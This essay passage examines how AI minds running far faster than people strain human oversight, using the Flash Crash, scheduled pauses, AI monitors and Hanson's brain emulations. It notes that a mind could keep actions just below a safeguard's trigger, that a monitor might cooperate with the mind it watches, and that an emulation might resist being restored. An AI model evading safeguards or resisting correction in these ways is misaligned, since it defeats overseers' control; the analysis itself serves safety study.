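Research in chemistry and materials science could go much faster where robots can do the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

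Medicine would probably be among the last fields to change. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, including six years of trials in people. Even if the mind did everything before the trials instantly, patients would still wait six years for the drug. The mind could design thousands of drugs in that time, but each would need volunteers, doctors and years of observation.

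## Human oversight of minds that think much faster

Slow experiments would hold back a fast mind's research but not its planning, which its supervisors would have to follow at human speed. People couldn't control a mind running a million times faster than the brain by watching it and reacting, because a one-second delay would give it 11.6 subjective days. They could limit its speed in advance, pause it on a schedule or rely on automatic safeguards. An automatic safeguard halted the US stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, but the programs it stopped were far simpler than a mind.

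### The argument

The case for worrying about speed has four premises:

1. People take from seconds to months to notice a problem, decide what to do and act.
2. A much faster mind can plan and carry out many steps in that time.
3. Some of those steps do harm that people can't easily undo.
4. Some fast minds will make serious mistakes, or have aims that conflict with those of the people in charge.

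If all four hold, a mistake or a hostile plan could run its course before anyone responded.

People already struggle when events leave them minutes to decide. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for an emergency phone call. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five. The table compares such intervals with the subjective time of two minds. One runs 225 times faster than a person, like the fastest of today's leading language models, and the other a million times faster.

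| Event | Outside time | At 225 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor presses a stop button | 1 second | 3.8 minutes | 11.6 days |
| A missile flies from Islamabad to Delhi | 5 minutes | 19 hours | 9.5 years |
| A missile flies from Moscow to Washington | 30 minutes | 4.7 days | 57 years |
| The staff go home for the weekend | 60 hours | 18 months | 6,800 years |
| Officials investigate a market crash | 147 days | 91 years | 400,000 years |

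Sandberg describes supervision as a control loop, in which a controller observes a system, corrects it and observes again. A controller that reacts too slowly makes things worse, like someone steering a boat who keeps correcting for where the boat was a moment ago. Speeding up the controller and the system equally changes nothing, but the loop can suddenly stop working if only the system speeds up.

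A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a problem doubles in size every d seconds of the mind's subjective time, the mind runs s times faster than a person, and a supervisor needs T seconds to respond. By then the problem has grown by a factor of

2^(sT ÷ d).

At a million-fold speed-up, one second is 11.6 subjective days for the mind. If a problem doubles every subjective day and the supervisor takes one second to respond, the problem becomes about 3,000 times larger. This applies only to problems that grow at the mind's pace, such as a flaw in software it is writing. Problems that depend on shipping goods or hiring people would grow much more slowly.

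Unequal speeds also give people and machines reasons to exclude slower participants. The slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, so fast systems get more done by dealing with each other. Sandberg notes that the pilot of a military drone is often the slowest part of the system and gets blamed for both poor performance and morally questionable decisions.

### Critch's slow-motion comparison

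Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, found that people who doubt the danger of AI usually ask for a story of how it would happen. When they hear one, they think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he describes instead showing them a video from a high-speed camera, in which people hardly move.

Critch suggests that humans would seem as still as plants or rocks to an AI running 10 million times faster than people. In one calendar year, such AIs would have 10 million subjective years to build a civilisation, and they might have as little regard for people as people have for insects. Critch uses a factor ten times the usual million, probably by assuming that neurons fire 100 times a second.

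Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people. The half who watched the video seemed to spend considerably more time thinking of ways things could go wrong. This suggests that the video holds people's attention, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

The video shows a much smaller speed-up than Critch claimed for AI. One reader calculated from its frame rates that the camera slowed events about 26 times. Some leading language models already exceed that speed-up, so humans can seem nearly frozen to a mind that runs far less than a million times faster. Another reader worried that the comparison would make people forget how long physical processes take and how hard the world is to predict even for a very fast mind.

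### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of machines outrunning their supervisors comes from the stock market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value is $50 times the S&P 500 share index. The main events, in Eastern time, were:

1. By the afternoon, share prices had already fallen about 4% because of worries about European debt.
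2. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion.
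4. At 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
5. At 2:45:33, trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
6. By 3:08, the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price.

The 9% rule was dangerous because the program's own sales added to the volume it was measuring. Suppose that each contract it sold changed hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale, and that other trading came to B contracts. The next minute's sales would be

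0.09 × (B + m × this minute's sales).

If m were above 11, the program would sell more and more each minute even if nobody else changed their behaviour. Below 11, the resales would still add to its selling, but the effect would level off. Much of the volume came from the same contracts being resold repeatedly, but the program's designers had treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

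CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed that this order caused the crash, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's trading in the E-mini. But daily volume is a poor measure of how much the market could absorb at once. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell.

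Bostrom writes that the high-frequency traders began to withdraw as prices fell, but in the trading records the most active of them kept to their usual pattern while slower market makers changed theirs. The fast programs could therefore contribute to the crash without malfunctioning, which fits Sandberg's warning that parts that work well individually can produce bad results together.

### What the five-second pause did

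The pause worked because the exchange had set it up in advance. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. When the exchange's computers detected that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, they stopped all trades. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. Soon after the crash, an official of the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, testified that the pause gives new orders time to arrive and restore the balance between buyers and sellers.

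The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted about 36 minutes, but people took far longer to understand it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the official findings to 30 September, 147 days later. In June, regulators approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The existing pause covered only the futures contract. During the crash, between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at one cent or $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

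Bostrom concludes that safeguards against very fast events have to be in place beforehand and work automatically. The crash strongly supports this. It also supports his point that a sensible instruction can have terrible results when a program keeps following it in a situation its designers didn't expect.

The comparison with a fast mind fails in other ways, and Bostrom calls the threat from trading programs "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence. The programs weren't trying to get around the safeguard, but a mind that knew the rule could keep every price change just below six points, or act in a market with no such rule. Although regulators could undo most of the damage by cancelling trades, which left both sides roughly where they started, they could not have reversed the leak of a secret or the release of a virus.

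The pause also stopped trading but left traders free to think. Five seconds is about 58 subjective days for a mind running a million times faster than the brain, so such a mind would be the best-prepared trader in the market when the auction opened. Its operators could deny it that time only by pausing the mind itself.

### Slow bodies and machines

A common objection is that a fast mind would still have to act through slow machines and people. One reader of Critch's post gave the example of a military drone, which wouldn't fly 100 times faster just because an AI was piloting it.

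Such delays give supervisors time, but only if they can recognise the plan. If a lorry takes an hour to deliver dangerous chemicals, the police have an hour to stop it. In that hour, a mind running a million times faster than a human brain has 114 subjective years to prepare for whatever they try. Another reader compared a 100-fold speed advantage to a war in which one side gets only four days a year.

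Many harmful actions don't require moving anything physical, because money, stolen data and instructions to other computers all travel electronically. Even without a body, a fast mind could also talk with thousands of people at once, hire some of them and set up companies through them. And if waiting for people slows an AI down, its owners have a commercial reason to let it act without waiting. Slow physical movement is therefore good protection against a sudden physical attack, but much weaker against computer sabotage or a plan made up of ordinary-looking business deals.

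### Slowing the mind down

Operators decide how much hardware a mind gets, so they could run it slowly or switch it off. Governments could also set speed limits. For example, Sandberg notes that they could require delays on stock exchanges that remove the advantage of high-frequency trading.

A stop button would help little at full speed, because someone would have to notice the problem first. Scheduled pauses are more promising because they don't depend on how fast anyone reacts. The operators could run the mind for one second, stop it, and read what it had written before letting it continue.

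The reading would take a long time. At the pace of human speech, the mind would write 2.5 million words in that second, and a person reading 240 words a minute would need 174 hours to get through them. If N people divided the text and read all of it, the mind's average speed-up would be at most

N × 240 ÷ 150 = 1.6 N.

If 1,000 people read everything the mind wrote, its speed-up would fall from a million-fold to 1,600-fold, which is still extremely fast. They might all miss a plan spread across many readers' shares of the text, and the text might leave out some of the mind's thinking. Reading only a sample would take less work but miss more.

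Competition makes any such limit hard to keep. Sandberg cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The race tends to produce an unsafe AI, and the risk rises if the teams know how much progress their rivals have made. A developer that paused its AI after every second would lose to one that didn't, unless both had to follow the same rule. So this objection shows that people could keep control if they were willing to give up most of the speed, but not whether they would be willing.

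Advance planning can help when there is too little time for a full debate. Bostrom distinguishes slow, moderate and fast transitions to superintelligence by how much time they leave for human decisions. Sandberg explains that people in a moderate transition could still use responses they had prepared earlier, such as cutting off a data centre's network connection under agreed conditions.

### Using fast AI to supervise fast AI

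Fast machines can monitor other fast machines. A car's airbag controller decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, well before the driver could react. An AI monitor running at the same speed as the mind it oversaw would remove the speed gap that human overseers face.

The people in charge would then have to trust the monitor. Sandberg calls this a delegation problem and compares it to governing an empire. If a province can rebel before an army arrives from the capital, the emperor has to give a local governor the power to respond, and the governor may rebel too. A monitor built like the mind it watches might share its faults or cooperate with it. But people could test the monitor for months before using it, and give it a narrow job, such as blocking certain actions. For a job that narrow, they could use a system simpler than the mind it supervises, as the exchange did.

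The monitor would also need a criterion for what to stop. Sandberg points out that a circuit breaker with the wrong trigger raises false alarms or misses real problems, and that having one can create a false sense of security. If the mind makes one decision per subjective minute, the monitor has to judge 1.44 billion decisions a day. Even a false alarm rate of one per million would then send its human supervisors an average of one false alarm every minute.

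This is probably the most useful reply to the argument from speed, because it doesn't require people to react faster or the mind to give up most of its advantage. The hard part of supervision comes before the mind starts, when people have to work out which actions are dangerous and whether the monitor is reliable.

### Speed and aims

Speed does little harm by itself. A fast mind that wanted what its supervisors wanted and understood them well could spend subjective weeks checking each action for side effects. It might stop and ask whenever it was unsure. On this view, researchers should worry more about an AI's aims and about people who would misuse it than about its speed.

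This is largely right about deliberate harm, but it doesn't cover mistakes. Nobody has shown that the mutual fund company intended a crash, and its program ran as instructed. Speed also matters for aims, because people usually discover bad aims by watching behaviour and correcting it, and a faster mind can do more before they finish. Even a well-meaning mind could act too early. Sandberg warns that fast, irreversible decisions remove options that people might have valued once they knew more.

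### Hanson's society of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) considers what would happen if fast minds became ordinary workers. He assumes that engineers learn to scan particular human brains and run them as emulations, or "ems", before anyone builds other AI that can do most human jobs. Ems can copy themselves, so employers soon have as many skilled workers as there is hardware to run them. Wages fall until they barely cover the cost of that hardware.

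The same cost determines how fast ems run. A brain does many things in parallel, so an em with twice as many processors can run about twice as fast, as Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Hanson expects cost to be proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. The fastest ems in that range would then cost a trillion times as much to run as the slowest. Far below human speed, storing an em's memories costs more than running it, so slowing it further saves little. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives one ten-billionth of human speed as Hanson's middle estimate of where this limit lies.

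Most ems would run about 1,000 times faster than people. Hanson expects their economy to double roughly every month, which they would experience as more than 80 years, so their skills would stay useful for most of a career. Managers and programmers would run faster. The few ems with robot bodies would need small ones, about two millimetres tall at the typical speed, because short limbs can move more quickly.

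Faster ems could not meet naturally over long distances. Two people can talk comfortably if each hears the other's reply within about 0.1 seconds of the subjective time they experience. For minds running s times faster, the greatest distance is

(speed of light × 0.1 seconds) ÷ 2s = 15,000 kilometres ÷ s.

| Speed-up | Greatest distance for a natural conversation | A 0.1-second link feels like |
|---|---|---|
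| 1 | 15,000 kilometres | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 kilometres | 1.7 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 28 hours |

Ems at the typical speed could meet anywhere in a city, but ems running a million times faster than people could hardly talk to anyone outside their own building. Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes about eight times apart, with faster ems having higher status and each class developing its own culture. One vote per em would work badly. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed instead, which would give a human a thousandth of the typical em's vote.

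Humans would play almost no part in running this society. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that they would live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. The ems would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law could protect humans, who might otherwise be easy targets for theft. This argument is reasonable for a stable society, but the whole era might last only a year or two. At the typical em's speed, that is one or two thousand years, and few human institutions have protected anyone's property for that long.

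The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that the book assumes ems are as human as the people they came from, and estimated that only about 2% of it is about biological humans. If ems turned out to have no feelings, a society that worked well for them would be good only for their human owners.

### Whether emulations would be safer than other AI

Hanson tries to predict this future but doesn't recommend it. Other writers have suggested emulation as a safer route to advanced AI, mainly because an accurate emulation would begin with a person's values. Its makers could choose someone with a long record of honesty and compare the em's behaviour with the original person's. They would know roughly what to expect, because people have thousands of years of experience with human motives. They could also start the em at human speed and raise it gradually. A few trustworthy ems could then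 do decades of safety research in a week and supervise faster machines.

An em that starts with human values may not keep them. Sandberg suggests that a mind or organisation has a "change budget", an amount of change it can absorb gradually without becoming something else, and that faster processing uses it up sooner. Suppose an em had a 0.1% chance in each subjective year of losing some value its makers cared about. The chance that it still had the value after n subjective years would be 0.999ⁿ.

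| Subjective time | Outside time at a million-fold speed-up | Chance of keeping the value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 53 minutes | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 8.8 hours | 37% |
| 10,000 years | 3.7 days | 0.005% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody has observed a human mind for more than about 120 years. A real mind might settle into its opinions instead of drifting at a steady rate. Hanson expects ems (brain emulations) to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger copies. At a million-fold speed-up, 300 subjective years would take about two and a half hours.

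Regular restarts could prevent much of this drift. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so operators could return an em to an earlier state if it changed too much. The em would lose what it had learned since then, apart from its notes. Someone would have to notice the change first, and the em might not want to go back.

Restarts would do less to counter changes in the values of a whole society. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, most of them very capable workaholics. Even if no em's values changed, the population's values would become those of the people whom employers copied most. Hanson also argues that new ways of life produce new values, and that ems would reject many of today's values. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants emulation in order to preserve human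 values.

Research on emulation could also produce a different kind of AI first. Scientists mapping brains might discover the cortex's learning rules long before they could copy a person's brain, and those rules could be enough to build a brain-like AI. This AI would have some of the brain's abilities without a particular person's character, and its makers might understand it less well than an emulation or a conventional program. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats this possibility as a major reason for caution about promoting emulation.

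As of 2026, emulation also seems very unlikely to come first. Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. Since then, language models have solved a famous problem in mathematics, while nobody has convincingly emulated even a worm. Emulation could come first only if developers stopped improving other AI for a long time, perhaps decades. Governments able to enforce such a halt could also use the time to make other kinds of AI safer.
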